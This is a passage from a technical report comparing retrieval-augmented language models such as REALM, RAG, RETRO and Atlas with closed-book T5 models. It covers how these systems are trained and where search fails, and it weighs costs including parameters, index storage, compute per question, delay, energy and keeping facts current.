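Reading 13 million passages for every question would be impractical, but nearly all of them have a weight close to zero. REALM therefore reads only the top five when it answers a question. In pre-training it uses eight, including an empty passage for gaps that need no outside information. Guu and colleagues computed the passage vectors in advance, so an approximate search can find the largest dot products without comparing the question with every passage.

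Nobody tells REALM which passage is the right one. Training adjusts the retriever and the reader together to make the correct answer more probable, and this changes each passage's relevance score in proportion to

r(z) = [p(y|z,x) / p(y|x) − 1] × p(z|x)

The result is positive when the correct answer's probability given a passage is higher than the weighted average. In the Roosevelt example, r is (0.9/0.58 − 1) × 0.6 = 0.33 for the biography and −0.33 for the other article, so the biography will rank higher next time. Guu and colleagues give a real case in which the model had to fill in the missing word "Fermat" in a sentence about 3 being a Fermat prime. BERT gave the word a probability of practically zero. REALM retrieved a passage about 257, another Fermat prime, and with that passage the reader gave the word a probability close to 1. Averaged over all eight passages, the probability was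 12.9%.

This kind of training fails easily. If the retriever starts with random vectors, it retrieves irrelevant passages, the reader learns to ignore them, and the retriever never gets a useful signal. Guu and colleagues avoided this by first training the retriever to find the passage that a given sentence came from. During pre-training, they excluded that passage from the results, since the reader could copy the missing word from it. They also had to recompute all 13 million passage vectors about every 500 training steps, because the vectors go out of date as the retriever changes.

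They removed or replaced one part at a time to see which parts mattered, and tested each version on development questions from Natural Questions. The last column gives the percentage of questions whose answer appeared in the top five passages before any fine-tuning on questions.

| Version | Exact match | Answer in top five passages |
|---|---|---|
| Full REALM | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| REALM's retriever with the earlier reader | 37.4 | 38.5 |
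| Earlier retriever with REALM's reader | 35.3 | 13.9 |
| Earlier retriever and reader (Lee and colleagues) | 31.3 | 13.9 |
| Pre-training with random spans hidden | 35.3 | 26.1 |
| Pre-training with random tokens hidden | 32.3 | 24.2 |
| Index refreshed 30 times less often | 28.7 | 15.1 |

These versions differ by up to 9.5 points although they have the same design and search the same text, so having an index only partly explains REALM's score. Most of the 6.9-point gain over the earlier system comes from better searching. REALM's retriever alone adds 6.1 points, and its reader alone adds 4.0.

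The choice of what to hide matters almost as much. With random tokens hidden, REALM scores only one point higher than the system without its pre-training. The model can fill many random gaps without any passage, so training does little to make the retriever rank relevant passages above irrelevant ones. Salient span masking also helped T5, which has no retriever, so some of its benefit here may come from facts that the reader memorised. But the share of questions with an answer in the top five passages fell from 38.5% with salient span masking to 24.2% with random masking, which suggests that salient span masking mainly improves the retriever.

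On the test questions, REALM scored up to 40.4%, more than T5-11B. But it copies its answer from a passage, so it can't answer correctly if the search finds no passage that contains the answer. It also reads each passage separately, so it can't combine facts from two passages.

### How RAG writes an answer from several passages

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) eased both limits with a system called RAG. People now use that name for almost any system that gives a language model retrieved text. The original system writes its answer token by token using BART-large, a language model with about 400 million parameters.

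RAG also skips the compute-heavy pre-training with search. Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned an existing retriever and generator together on questions and answers. They left the passage vectors unchanged, so they built the index of 21 million Wikipedia passages only once. But RAG started with a retriever that had already learned from questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA paired with passages that contain the answers, whereas REALM had no such labels.

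Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of combining the passages. RAG-Sequence assumes that a single passage lies behind the whole answer. It works out the probability of the full answer for each passage and then averages:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ_z p(z|x) × Π_i p(yᵢ | x, z, earlier tokens)

RAG-Token averages over the passages again at every token, so different passages can supply different parts of the answer:

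p(y|x) ≈ Π_i Σ_z p(z|x) × p(yᵢ | x, z, earlier tokens)

Π means the terms are multiplied. Suppose two passages have equal weight and the answer has two tokens. One passage makes the first token 90% probable and the second 10%, and the other does the reverse. RAG-Sequence gives the answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. RAG-Token gives it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

This helped when the model had to write a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway that named two of his novels. One passage had most of the weight when the model began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, and another when it began *A Farewell to Arms*. The weights evened out after the first word of each title, apparently because BART could complete the titles without the passages. The choice between RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token hardly mattered for short answers, with scores of 44.5% and 44.1% on Natural Questions.

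When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, RAG got most Natural Questions wrong, but it still answered 11.8% correctly, using either clues in the passages or what BART had memorised. A system that copies its answers from the passages would have scored zero on these questions.

### RETRO and the ratio of 25 to one

REALM and RAG search once per question. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, built a model called RETRO that searches again after every 64 tokens, so it can use retrieval for any kind of text. It works in four steps:

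1. RETRO divides the text into chunks of 64 tokens.
2. An unchanging BERT model turns each chunk into a vector, and a search finds the stored chunks with the closest vectors.
3. The database returns each of these chunks along with the 64 tokens that followed it in its original document.
4. A small encoder processes the retrieved text, and extra layers in the main model draw on the result while predicting the next chunk.

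The text retrieved for one chunk can influence only the tokens that come after that chunk. The continuations in step 3, which show how similar texts went on, were the most useful part. In a test with a small model, the continuations alone gave 56% of the full benefit, compared with 22% for the matching chunks alone.

Borgeaud and colleagues reported that RETRO, with 7.5 billion parameters and a database of 1.75 trillion tokens, performed comparably to GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 on the Pile, a collection of many kinds of text, "despite using 25× fewer parameters". GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and Jurassic-1 has 178 billion, so the ratio is closer to 23 or 24. Scores on the Pile measure how well a model predicts the text, not how many questions it can answer.

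Borgeaud and colleagues did not compare RETRO with GPT-3 because Jurassic-1 and Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, had already beaten GPT-3 on almost every part of the Pile. RETRO beat both of those models on most parts, but on mathematics problems and technical chat logs it was no better than the team's own 7-billion-parameter model without retrieval.

GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 also came from other developers, who trained them on different text. Even without retrieval, the 7-billion-parameter model beat Jurassic-1 at predicting books, probably because its training text included so many of them. Comparing models with and without retrieval that were trained on the same text is cleaner and gives a smaller figure. On some datasets, adding retrieval helped about as much as a tenfold increase in parameters.

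A database of this size may also contain the test itself. Borgeaud and colleagues removed documents that closely resembled test documents, but some overlap remained. On a test made from Wikipedia articles, perplexity was 23.0 without retrieval, 19.0 with retrieval from Wikipedia alone, and 3.9 with retrieval from the full database. They attribute part of the drop from 19.0 to 3.9 to copied text. Copying doesn't explain the whole gain, because RETRO still beat the models without retrieval on passages that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with their closest match in the database.

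On Natural Questions, RETRO scored 45.5%, against 30.4% for the plain model. A T5-based system that read the passages differently scored 51.4%. Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that RETRO relied too little on the text it retrieved.

### Atlas and the ratio of 50 to one

*Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) uses that T5-based method, called Fusion-in-Decoder. T5 has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. The encoder reads the question with each passage separately, and the decoder then uses all the encoded passages at once. Atlas can therefore combine facts from different passages, while the computation needed for encoding grows only in proportion to the number of passages. If the encoder read them all as one long text, part of that computation would grow with the square of the text's length.

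Training uses T5 to measure how probable each retrieved passage makes the correct answer, then adjusts the retriever to give more weight to the passages that helped most. REALM's method is similar and also needs no labelled passages.

Atlas, with 11 billion parameters, scored 42.4% on Natural Questions after seeing only 64 example questions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, about 50 times as many, scored 39.6%. But the models differed in more than size. Izacard and colleagues fine-tuned Atlas on the examples, while PaLM only had them in its prompt, with its parameters unchanged. Atlas could also search nearly 400 million passages, which don't count as parameters.

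The date of those passages also matters. Google users typed the questions around mid-2018, and some answers have changed since then. When Atlas searched only Wikipedia, it scored 45.1% with a copy from December 2018 and 41.3% with one from December 2021. That 3.8-point difference is larger than Atlas's 2.8-point lead over PaLM, although it beat PaLM with every copy that Izacard and colleagues tried.

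Adding a search component to T5 only for fine-tuning helped little. With 64 training examples, the 3-billion-parameter version scored 6.5% without retrieval, 9.0% with retrieval added only for fine-tuning, and between 39.9% and 45.0% when it was also pre-trained with retrieved passages. Most of that improvement came from T5 learning to use the passages, since it reached 39.9% even when the retriever stayed fixed during pre-training. The 6.5% score without retrieval makes retrieval look more helpful than it would with more examples, because T5-3B reached about 30% when Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned it on the full training set.

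Atlas did much worse on MMLU's exam questions. With five examples per subject, it scored 47.9%, a little better than GPT-3, which has 16 times as many parameters. Chinchilla, with only six times as many parameters as Atlas, scored about 20 points higher. A system that looks 50 times more efficient on one test can therefore fall behind a moderately larger model on another.

MMLU includes questions on law, algebra and moral reasoning, which a retrieved passage rarely settles by itself. The correct option appeared word for word in the top 25 passages for only 30% of the questions. A version of Atlas trained on all the subjects together was right 55% of the time when the correct option did not appear, compared with 77% when it appeared more than 15 times. Some of that difference may arise because easier questions are about topics that more people write about.

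A model that uses retrieval can be updated without retraining by replacing its documents, an advantage that comparisons of size don't capture. Izacard and colleagues collected questions whose answers had changed between 2017 and 2020, such as which club the footballer Theo Walcott played for. They trained Atlas on the 2017 answers, then replaced its 2017 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2020. Without further training, its score on the 2020 answers rose from 1.5% to 53.1%. T5, which has no document collection to replace, scored 2.9%.

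### Models that search for themselves

In all these systems, the designers decided when to search and how many passages to read. Many current models make those decisions themselves. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a chatbot that decides whether a message needs a web search and writes the search queries.

*LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested models with a typical search set-up. At each step the model can search the web, open a page from the results, or give its final answer. It can make up to five searches and open up to five pages, and each search returns ten results with a title, an address and a short excerpt. Other systems retrieve far more. In *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026), a standard search agent made an average of 44 requests and received about 870 documents for each question in a difficult set, while REALM reads five passages.

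Zhang and colleagues write their questions from recent news, so that models are unlikely to have learned the answers in training. *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026), by Braintrust, which sells software for evaluating models, uses 1,329 of these questions to compare four models with and without search. A model marks the answers, accepting different wording, and the figures are the percentages marked correct.

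| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 2.8 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.1 | 80.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.7 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.7 | 84.8 |

Search reduced the differences between the models from 48 points to less than 6. For someone who wanted only recent news, a model that had memorised very little would do almost as well as one that had memorised a lot.

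The gain from search depends heavily on the age of the facts. Search added 53 points to GPT-5.6 Terra's score for events eight or nine months old at the time of the test, but only 18 points for events 14 to 16 months old, mainly because the model could already answer more of those questions without search. Search should add even less on Natural Questions or TriviaQA, where most of the facts are older.

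Zhang and colleagues report that the best models answered 82.9% of TriviaQA and 62.5% of SimpleQA correctly without the internet, so search could add at most about 17 and 38 points. An older or weaker model has more to gain. Tavily, a company that sells web search to AI developers, reports that GPT-4.1 scored 93.3% on SimpleQA with its search, about 52 points more than without it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found gains of 27 to 42 points when models had to check factual claims, many of them about things that change, such as company revenues.

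### When search fails

A model with a search engine can still miss the right page. One of the news questions asks for the number of service games Carlos Alcaraz lost in winning the 2022 US Open plus the number of sets he played in winning it again in 2025. With one search tool, GPT-5.6 Terra found both numbers, 24 and 22, and answered 46. With another, it found no source for the 24, counted the 22 twice and answered 44. Braintrust found that most disagreements between the two tools arose this way, with the model calculating correctly from whatever numbers it had.

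*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests how well models answer hard questions when search can't find the evidence. The researchers gave six models a collection of documents from which they had removed everything that supported the correct answers. Without search, the models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When they searched the collection, this fell to 6.2%. The test is harsher than ordinary use because some of the remaining documents were deliberately misleading. Even so, the models could have kept the answers they would have given without searching, but they often abandoned them.

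Models may also fail to use the evidence they find. In the same study, they used fewer than a third of the supporting documents within three steps of retrieving them. Some models answer without opening the pages they find. *Retrieved but Not Read* found that 20% of answers to sports questions were out of date when models relied on the short excerpts in search results, compared with 2% when they cited a page they had opened. The 2% figure is based on only 48 answers.

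Questions that require a lot of reasoning gain less from search. Zhang and colleagues cite GPT-5, whose score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, rose only from 24.8% to 30.7%. Scores on questions that need many facts have improved more, but these questions remain hard to answer completely. On WideSearch, where a model must fill in a whole table from the web, the best score that OpenRouter had recorded by August 2026 was 84.0%. That score gives credit for individual entries, so the share of tables that are entirely correct is probably much lower.

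Searching more doesn't reliably lead a model to the right answer on a hard question. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 91% of the news questions correctly when it searched once, but only 49% when it searched five times or more. The extra searches probably didn't cause the errors, since a model keeps searching when a question is difficult.

What a model has memorised also affects how well it searches. In *LiveBrowseComp*, more than half of the queries contained information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in retrieved text. The models often guessed an answer and then looked for support. The paper then introduces 335 new questions about obscure events from the previous 90 days. No model could guess more than 2% of the answers. With search, models scored 25 to 40 points lower on these questions than on the older ones, although both sets took people about the same effort to answer.

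Some researchers are trying to remove memorised facts so that a model has to rely on the text it receives. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trains models on text with the names disguised. A model with 3 billion parameters then answered only 3.8% of one set of factual questions from memory, compared with 40.3% after ordinary training. Models trained this way were also better at estimating how likely they were to be right when answering from a supplied passage. However, a model with so few memorised facts might struggle to find that passage itself, because it would have little basis for choosing search terms.

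## What counts as the cost

REALM, with 330 million parameters, scores higher than T5-11B on Natural Questions, so premise 4 makes it the more efficient model. But REALM also needs 13 million passages of Wikipedia, an index of them and a search for every question, and its parameter count includes none of these. Someone choosing between the two systems could reasonably care about any of these costs:

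| Cost | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | Numbers that training sets | Indexes, documents, and how often the model uses each parameter |
| Stored numbers | Parameters plus index values | How many bits each number takes |
| Memory | Bytes on disk or in a running machine | Speed |
| Training compute | Operations or chip-hours before release | Everything that happens after release |
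| Compute per question | Operations needed for one answer | Time spent moving data |
| Delay | Seconds a user waits | How many machines are working |
| Energy | Electricity for training and use | How that electricity was produced |
| Upkeep | Work needed to keep facts current | Hard to express as one number |

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) shows that comparing models by parameter count can rank them in the opposite order from comparing them by computation. A Universal Transformer reuses one set of parameters in every layer, so it performs well for its parameter count but poorly for the computation it needs. The reverse is true of a Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model.

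The length of the input also affects how long a model takes to run. Dehghani and colleagues timed an image model that cuts each picture into squares. With squares 8 pixels wide, it had 86.5 million parameters and took 7.17 milliseconds per image. With squares 64 pixels wide, it had 95.3 million parameters but ran 65 times faster, at 0.11 milliseconds, because it had far fewer squares to process. The coarser version may well recognise less. A small language model that has to read many passages is slowed by the length of its input in the same way.

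Dehghani and colleagues considered parameter count the most problematic of the usual measures when researchers report it alone. They also said that these measures mostly rise together within a single family of models. Size is therefore a reasonable way to rank the four T5 models, but not to rank T5 against REALM. According to *The Framework Tax* (2023), neither the number of operations nor the number of parameters reliably predicts how fast a model runs in practice.

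Question-answering systems show the same reversals. *A Survey for Efficient Open Domain Question Answering* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects the sizes, speeds and scores of several dozen. The table below includes three that have not yet appeared in this report. DPR provided the retriever that RAG started from, and DPR's own reader copies answers out of passages. BPR is a version of DPR that reduces each passage vector to a string of bits. RePAQ has no reader. It searches 65 million questions and answers that another model wrote from Wikipedia in advance, finds the stored question most like the new one, and returns its answer.

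| System | Models (GB) | Index (GB) | Questions per second | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 1.32 | 18 | 8.4 | 39.2 |
| DPR | 1.32 | 65 | 1.6 | 41.5 |
| BPR | 1.32 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 41.6 |
| RePAQ (base) | 0.04 | 220 | 1,400 | 40.9 |
| RAG-Sequence | 2.5 | 65 | 0.8 | 44.5 |
| T5.1.1, 11 billion, with salient span masking | 45.27 | 0 | not given | 35.2 |

The first four systems score within 2.4 points of each other. RePAQ has by far the smallest model and the highest speed, but it needs the most memory. The speeds were measured on different machines, so small differences between them mean little. Designers can also accept a larger index in exchange for speed. Adding a network of links between neighbouring vectors made DPR 3.6 times faster and lowered its score by only 0.3 points, but its index grew from 65 to 151 GB.

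### Counting the index

Lewis and colleagues counted 626 million trainable parameters in RAG, made up of 406 million in BART-large and 110 million in each of two encoders, one for questions and one for passages. By that count, T5-11B is nearly 18 times as large. They acknowledged that RAG's index holds another 15.3 billion values, which they did not count because they are not trainable parameters. The distinction is a fine one, since a trained encoder produced every one of those values. (The figure assumes 21 million vectors of 728 numbers. BERT-base, the encoder they used, produces 768, which would give 16.1 billion.)

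With the index included, RAG holds 15.9 billion numbers, about 45% more than T5-11B. The space they take up depends on the precision of each number, so a fair comparison gives every system the same precision:

| System | Numbers held | At 32 bits | At 16 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 15.9 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 44 GB | 22 GB | 11 GB |
| REALM (estimate) | 2 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |

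The estimate for REALM assumes that each passage vector has 128 numbers, as in the earlier system that REALM extends. Zhang and colleagues list 18 GB for REALM's index, which is more than such vectors would need, perhaps because it includes the passages. With either figure, REALM is smaller than T5-11B at equal precision, while RAG is larger.

RAG also needs the text it retrieves from. The 21 million passages take up about 13 GB uncompressed, going by Zhang and colleagues' measurements of DPR, which uses the same collection. Running the original RAG took about 100 GB of system memory. Lewis and colleagues later compressed the index, reducing this to 36 GB.

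Storing two systems at different precisions can reverse which one appears to need less memory. Lewis and colleagues point out that 8 bits per index value are enough. An 8-bit index with 32-bit models would take about 18 GB, compared with 44 GB for a 32-bit T5-11B. But developers can also round T5's parameters to 8 bits, which would reduce them to about 11 GB. Allen-Zhu and Li found no measurable loss of stored knowledge when they did this to their own models.

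An index can be compressed well below 8 bits per value. BPR keeps roughly one bit per value, which shrinks DPR's index from 65 GB to about 2 GB without lowering its score. Product quantization, which replaces pieces of each vector with the nearest entry in a short list, reaches the same size but lowers DPR's score by about three points. Parameters seem much less compressible, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models lost most of their capacity at 4 bits. Counting each index value as one parameter therefore overstates the storage an index needs.

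### A competition on total size

The EfficientQA competition at NeurIPS 2020 had three tracks with a size restriction, and in these the organisers avoided choosing what to count by measuring the whole submission (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021, *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*). Each team submitted a self-contained package, and its size on disk included the code, documents, index and parameters. The organisers wrote a hidden test set in the style of Natural Questions. They also had people check the answers, because exact match had again marked many correct answers wrong.

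| Track | Best system by exact match | Exact match | Judged definitely correct by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Microsoft's UnitedQA | 54.0 | 65.8 |
| 6 GiB | Facebook AI | 53.3 | 65.2 |
| 500 MiB | University College London and Facebook AI | 33.4 | 39.4 |
| Smallest system above 25% | University College London and Facebook AI, 29 MB | 26.8 | 32.5 |

Every winner used retrieval, but what it retrieved depended on the size limit. UnitedQA used the full English Wikipedia and read 100 passages per question. Facebook's 6 GiB (about 6.4 GB) system reduced 26 million passages to 18.8 million by discarding articles whose titles and categories suggested they were unlikely to be useful. It then cut each passage's vector from 768 numbers to 256 and stored each number in 2 bits, so a vector took 64 bytes instead of the 3,072 needed for a full vector at 32 bits per number. With compressed text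 and 16-bit parameters as well, the system fitted under the limit and scored within a point of the unlimited systems.

Most of Wikipedia no longer fit in 500 MiB. The winner by exact match stored 2.3 million generated questions with their answers, much like RePAQ. A system from the South Korean company Naver kept 1.2 million passages and used one small model for both searching and reading. It scored slightly lower by exact match, but people judged 42.2% of its answers correct, compared with 39.4% of the winner's. The 29 MB system kept just 40,000 generated questions, plus those from the existing data sets.

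The organisers also supplied closed-book T5 models for comparison. A T5 with about 3 billion parameters, trained with salient span masking, took up 5.65 GB and scored 28%, roughly half the score of Facebook's system of similar size. The 29 MB system scored within about a point of that T5 and was nearly 200 times smaller. T5-Small scored 17.6% at 500 MiB.

These results are strong evidence that retrieval uses storage efficiently, even when the index and documents count toward the total size. The comparison was uneven, though, because the T5 models were baselines, while teams had worked for months to compress their own systems. At 4 bits per parameter, T5-11B would have fitted under the 6 GiB limit. But the uncompressed 11-billion-parameter T5.1.1 with salient span masking scores only 35.2% on the original Natural Questions, so compressing it would hardly have closed the gap. The competition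 also set no limit on computation, so its winners could use as much as they liked on each question.

### Arithmetic per question

A small model that reads several passages can do as much arithmetic as a large one that reads only the question. At about two operations per parameter for each token, rough estimates for REALM and T5-11B are:

- REALM's reader has 110 million parameters and reads five passages of up to 288 tokens, or 1,440 tokens. That takes 2 × 110 million × 1,440 = 0.32 trillion operations.
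- T5-11B might read a question of 15 tokens and write an answer of 5. Roughly half its parameters process the question and the other half write the answer, so each token uses about 5.5 billion parameters. That takes 2 × 5.5 billion × 20 = 0.22 trillion operations.

The estimate for T5-11B is halved because T5 is split into an encoder and a decoder. As Dehghani and colleagues note, this gives it about half the compute of a single-stack model with the same number of parameters. Without the halving, the estimate would be 0.44 trillion. REALM therefore uses somewhere between 0.7 and 1.4 times as much arithmetic as T5-11B, despite having a thirty-fourth of the parameters. The estimates ignore some smaller computations, such as encoding the question, and depend on the assumed lengths of the question and passages. A longer question or shorter passages would lower REALM's arithmetic relative to T5's.

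RAG does considerably more arithmetic per question than T5-11B. In Lewis and colleagues' tests, RAG-Token read 15 passages per question and RAG-Sequence read 50. If each 100-word passage is 130 tokens, plus 15 for the question and 5 for the answer, the same method gives 0.9 trillion operations for RAG-Token and 3 trillion for RAG-Sequence. By this estimate, RAG-Sequence has about one-eighteenth of T5-11B's parameters but does about 14 times as much arithmetic. A comparison of parameter counts doesn't show this extra arithmetic, though it isn't wasted, since RAG-Sequence also answers more questions correctly.

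Comparing models with equal compute can be unfair too. Dehghani and colleagues describe a study in which researchers shrank BERT to 20 million parameters so that it would need no more arithmetic than a new model with 425 million. The small BERT had too little capacity to be a serious competitor.

### Delay and energy

Systems that do similar amounts of arithmetic can take different amounts of time to answer. Zhang and colleagues timed DPR at 0.91 seconds per question, with 75% spent searching and 24% reading. Yet comparing one question with 21 million vectors takes only about 32 billion operations, a tenth of what REALM's reader does. The search was probably slow because the computer had to go through a 65 GB index. At 100 GB per second, a plausible speed for ordinary memory, that alone would take 0.65 seconds.

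T5-11B has a similar problem, since it has to fetch its decoder's parameters from memory for every token it writes. At 16 bits each, its parameters take up 22 GB, too much for the single 12 GB graphics processor on which Guu and colleagues could run all of REALM. REALM is more practical for someone with only that processor, even though the two systems do about the same amount of arithmetic.

*RAGMark* (2026) measures each stage of current retrieval systems separately. An index of 9.2 million passages, with 768 16-bit numbers per vector, takes up about 14 GB, and some newer encoders produce vectors four times as long. Search takes tens of milliseconds when the index fits in a graphics processor's memory, but can take orders of magnitude longer when the index has to stay in ordinary memory. In simple systems, writing the answer now usually takes longer than searching, though searching can still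 take longer when a very large index is paired with a small model.

The steps around the search can take longer than the search itself. *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that retrieves stored material to help with school maths problems. Preparing the query took 683 milliseconds and the vector search took 0.10 milliseconds. The whole process took 3.2 seconds, compared with 3.7 seconds for a model that reasoned at length without retrieval. Shorter reasoning may account for much of that saving, and the task involves few facts, so the result doesn't show that retrieval speeds up answers to factual questions.

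Delay also grows with the size of the collection, but less than proportionally. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), going from 5,000 to 50,000 documents raised the time within which a standard system finished 95% of requests by about 87%, to about 7 seconds. Delay also depended heavily on the system's design. At 50,000 documents, a system that also compressed the retrieved text took about 18 seconds but kept its answers closer to the sources. The fastest version always took less than 0.3 seconds but retrieved much less relevant text. All these collections are tiny compared with Wikipedia.

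Reading less text saves energy as well as time. In *RAGMark*, selecting the most relevant passages and then removing unneeded words from them cut energy use by up to 66%. Comparing the energy use of T5 and REALM would require running both on the same equipment, because it can't be inferred from parameter or operation counts. Zhang and colleagues point out that low energy use does not guarantee low carbon emissions.

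### Training cost and GPU-hours

Zhen and colleagues compared three knowledge-enhanced models by GPU-hours, the number of graphics processors (GPUs) multiplied by the hours of training.

| Model | Hardware | Hours | GPU-hours | What the added knowledge is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentiLARE | 4 RTX 2080 Ti | 20 | 80 | Judging whether a text is positive or negative |
| DKPLM | 8 V100, 16 GB | 12 | 96 | Understanding rarely mentioned entities |
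| CoLAKE | 8 V100, 32 GB | 38 | 304 | Connecting text with a knowledge graph |

The comparison ranked SentiLARE as the most efficient and CoLAKE as the least, after allowing for the V100 being the faster processor. But efficiency relates a cost to a result, and these models were trained for different kinds of results. SentiLARE's 80 GPU-hours were spent on learning to judge sentiment, so they don't measure how much computation a model needs to learn facts. The GPU-hours also exclude the training of the existing language models on which all three build.

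DKPLM and CoLAKE can be compared because researchers tested both on LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts. On the questions drawn from Wikidata, DKPLM scored 32.0% and CoLAKE 28.8%, according to Zhen and colleagues' table. DKPLM therefore recalled more facts with about a third of the GPU time. This comparison is meaningful, unlike the ranking of all three models, although the models differ in other respects too.

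Comparisons of training time can also easily make a new method look better than it is. Dehghani and colleagues warn against claims that a new method nearly matches an old one at a fraction of the training cost, because the old method's developers may never have tried to reduce that cost. In their example, an image model improved faster on a short training schedule than on a long one but ended up less accurate.

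REALM took far less computation to train than T5-11B. T5-11B processed about a trillion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10²² operations. Guu and colleagues pre-trained REALM for 200,000 steps, with 512 examples per step and up to eight passages per example. They used 64 of Google's TPU chips for this and another 16 to keep recomputing the passage vectors. A generous estimate for all of it, including BERT's original training, is about 10²¹ operations, a thirtieth of T5-11B's total. However, T5 can also translate and summarise, so not all of its training computation should count towards question answering.

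### When use outweighs training

A model is trained once but uses compute every time it answers a question. Each token takes about three times as many operations in training as in use, so answering questions has used more compute than training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it saw in training. For T5-11B, that is 3 trillion tokens, or 150 billion short questions. A research model will probably never process that many, but a chatbot of that size would in three days if it handled a trillion tokens a day.

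By the estimates above, T5-11B uses nearly 3 trillion fewer operations per question than RAG-Sequence. It would have to answer more than 10 billion questions to make up for the computation used to train it, ignoring RAG's higher score and the much smaller amount of computation used to train RAG. RAG therefore uses less computation overall for a small organisation, but T5-11B could use less for a service with billions of users. Dehghani and colleagues cite estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that 80 to 90% of machine-learning computing in 2019 went on using models rather than training them. Both companies sell computing for that purpose, and the estimates predate chatbots with a mass audience.

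Developers can also move work from question time to training. Han, He and colleagues (2026) gave a language model with 7 billion parameters retrieved passages in advance and trained an attached memory to reproduce their effect (*From Lookups to Lessons*). The system needs no index or search at question time, but the memory adds 1.54 billion parameters. The memory raised the average score on five sets of questions from 32.8% to 34.5%, with partial credit for answers that overlapped with the correct ones.

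Building such a memory takes a lot of temporary storage, which is not included in the size of the finished model. An earlier method needed 602 GiB for about one sixty-fourth of Wikipedia, and Han and colleagues reduced this to 32 GiB. Storage grows in proportion to the text, so all of Wikipedia would still need about 2,000 GiB, compared with about 38,000 GiB for the earlier method.

### Changing a fact

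Facts go out of date, and the work needed to correct them depends on where they are stored. A closed-book model such as T5 needs further training, whether or not it learned the fact from a special training task. Developers can correct an entity memory one vector at a time, but Zhen and colleagues note that the main model also needs retraining if it learned to use those vectors during pre-training. Han and colleagues' memory would presumably need more training too, since it no longer uses the passages.

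To update a passage in a retrieval system, someone edits the text and an encoder recomputes its vector. Encoding a 130-token passage takes about 30 billion operations, less than T5-11B needs to answer a single question. Recomputing all 21 million vectors in RAG's index would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, around one fifty-thousandth of the number used to train T5-11B. Developers have to recompute the whole index whenever they change the passage encoder, which is why REALM took so much computation to train for its size.

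Lewis and colleagues tested whether replacing RAG's copy of Wikipedia would update its answers, using 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 copy, RAG named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 copy it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the years didn't match, it got only 4% to 12% right. Keeping the system current also takes human work that none of these figures include, since somebody has to notice that a fact has changed and correct every passage that states it.

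## Comparing knowledge-enhanced models with T5 at the same score

Premise 3, that knowledge-enhanced models reach the same scores with far fewer parameters, is based on one table in Zhen and colleagues' survey. The scores in that table are exact-match scores.

| Model | Parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220 million | 25.9 | 29.1 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 28.5 | 32.2 |
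| T5-3B | 3 billion | 30.4 | 34.4 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 34.5 | 37.4 |
| Entities as Experts | 367 million | – | 39.0 |
| REALM | 330 million | 40.4 | 40.7 |
| RAG-Token | 626 million | 44.1 | 45.5 |
| RAG-Sequence | 626 million | 44.5 | 45.2 |

Zhen and colleagues note that the knowledge-enhanced models all beat T5-11B with a small fraction of its parameters, and they conclude that adding knowledge properly is an efficient way to improve performance. Guu and colleagues had written in 2020 that REALM beat T5-11B "while being 30 times smaller". (The parameter counts in their table give a ratio of 34.) For contrast, they said that T5 gained only about 5 points by growing fiftyfold from Base to 11B, which is too low. The T5 scores they list rise by 7.5 points on Natural Questions and 8.3 on WebQuestions over that range. Five points is roughly the gain from T5-Large to T5-11B, a fifteenfold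 increase in parameters.

The survey's scores for the knowledge-enhanced models match the papers that introduced them. Its T5 scores are a mixture.

### Two versions of the T5 scores

All the T5 scores come from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, which Roberts and colleagues revised during 2020. In an earlier version, they fine-tuned each model on all the available training questions and tested the model they had at the end. In the final version, they held out a tenth of those questions to choose the best model, and the scores on these two tests were lower.

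| Model | Natural Questions, earlier | Natural Questions, final | WebQuestions, earlier | WebQuestions, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 27.0 | 25.9 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| T5-Large | 29.8 | 28.5 | 32.2 | 30.6 |
| T5-3B | 32.1 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 33.6 |
| T5-11B | 34.5 | 32.6 | 37.4 | 37.2 |
| T5-11B with salient span masking | 36.6 | 34.8 | 44.7 | 40.8 |
| T5.1.1-XXL with salient span masking | 37.9 | 35.2 | 43.5 | 42.8 |

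T5.1.1-XXL is the 11-billion-parameter model of the later T5.1.1 series.

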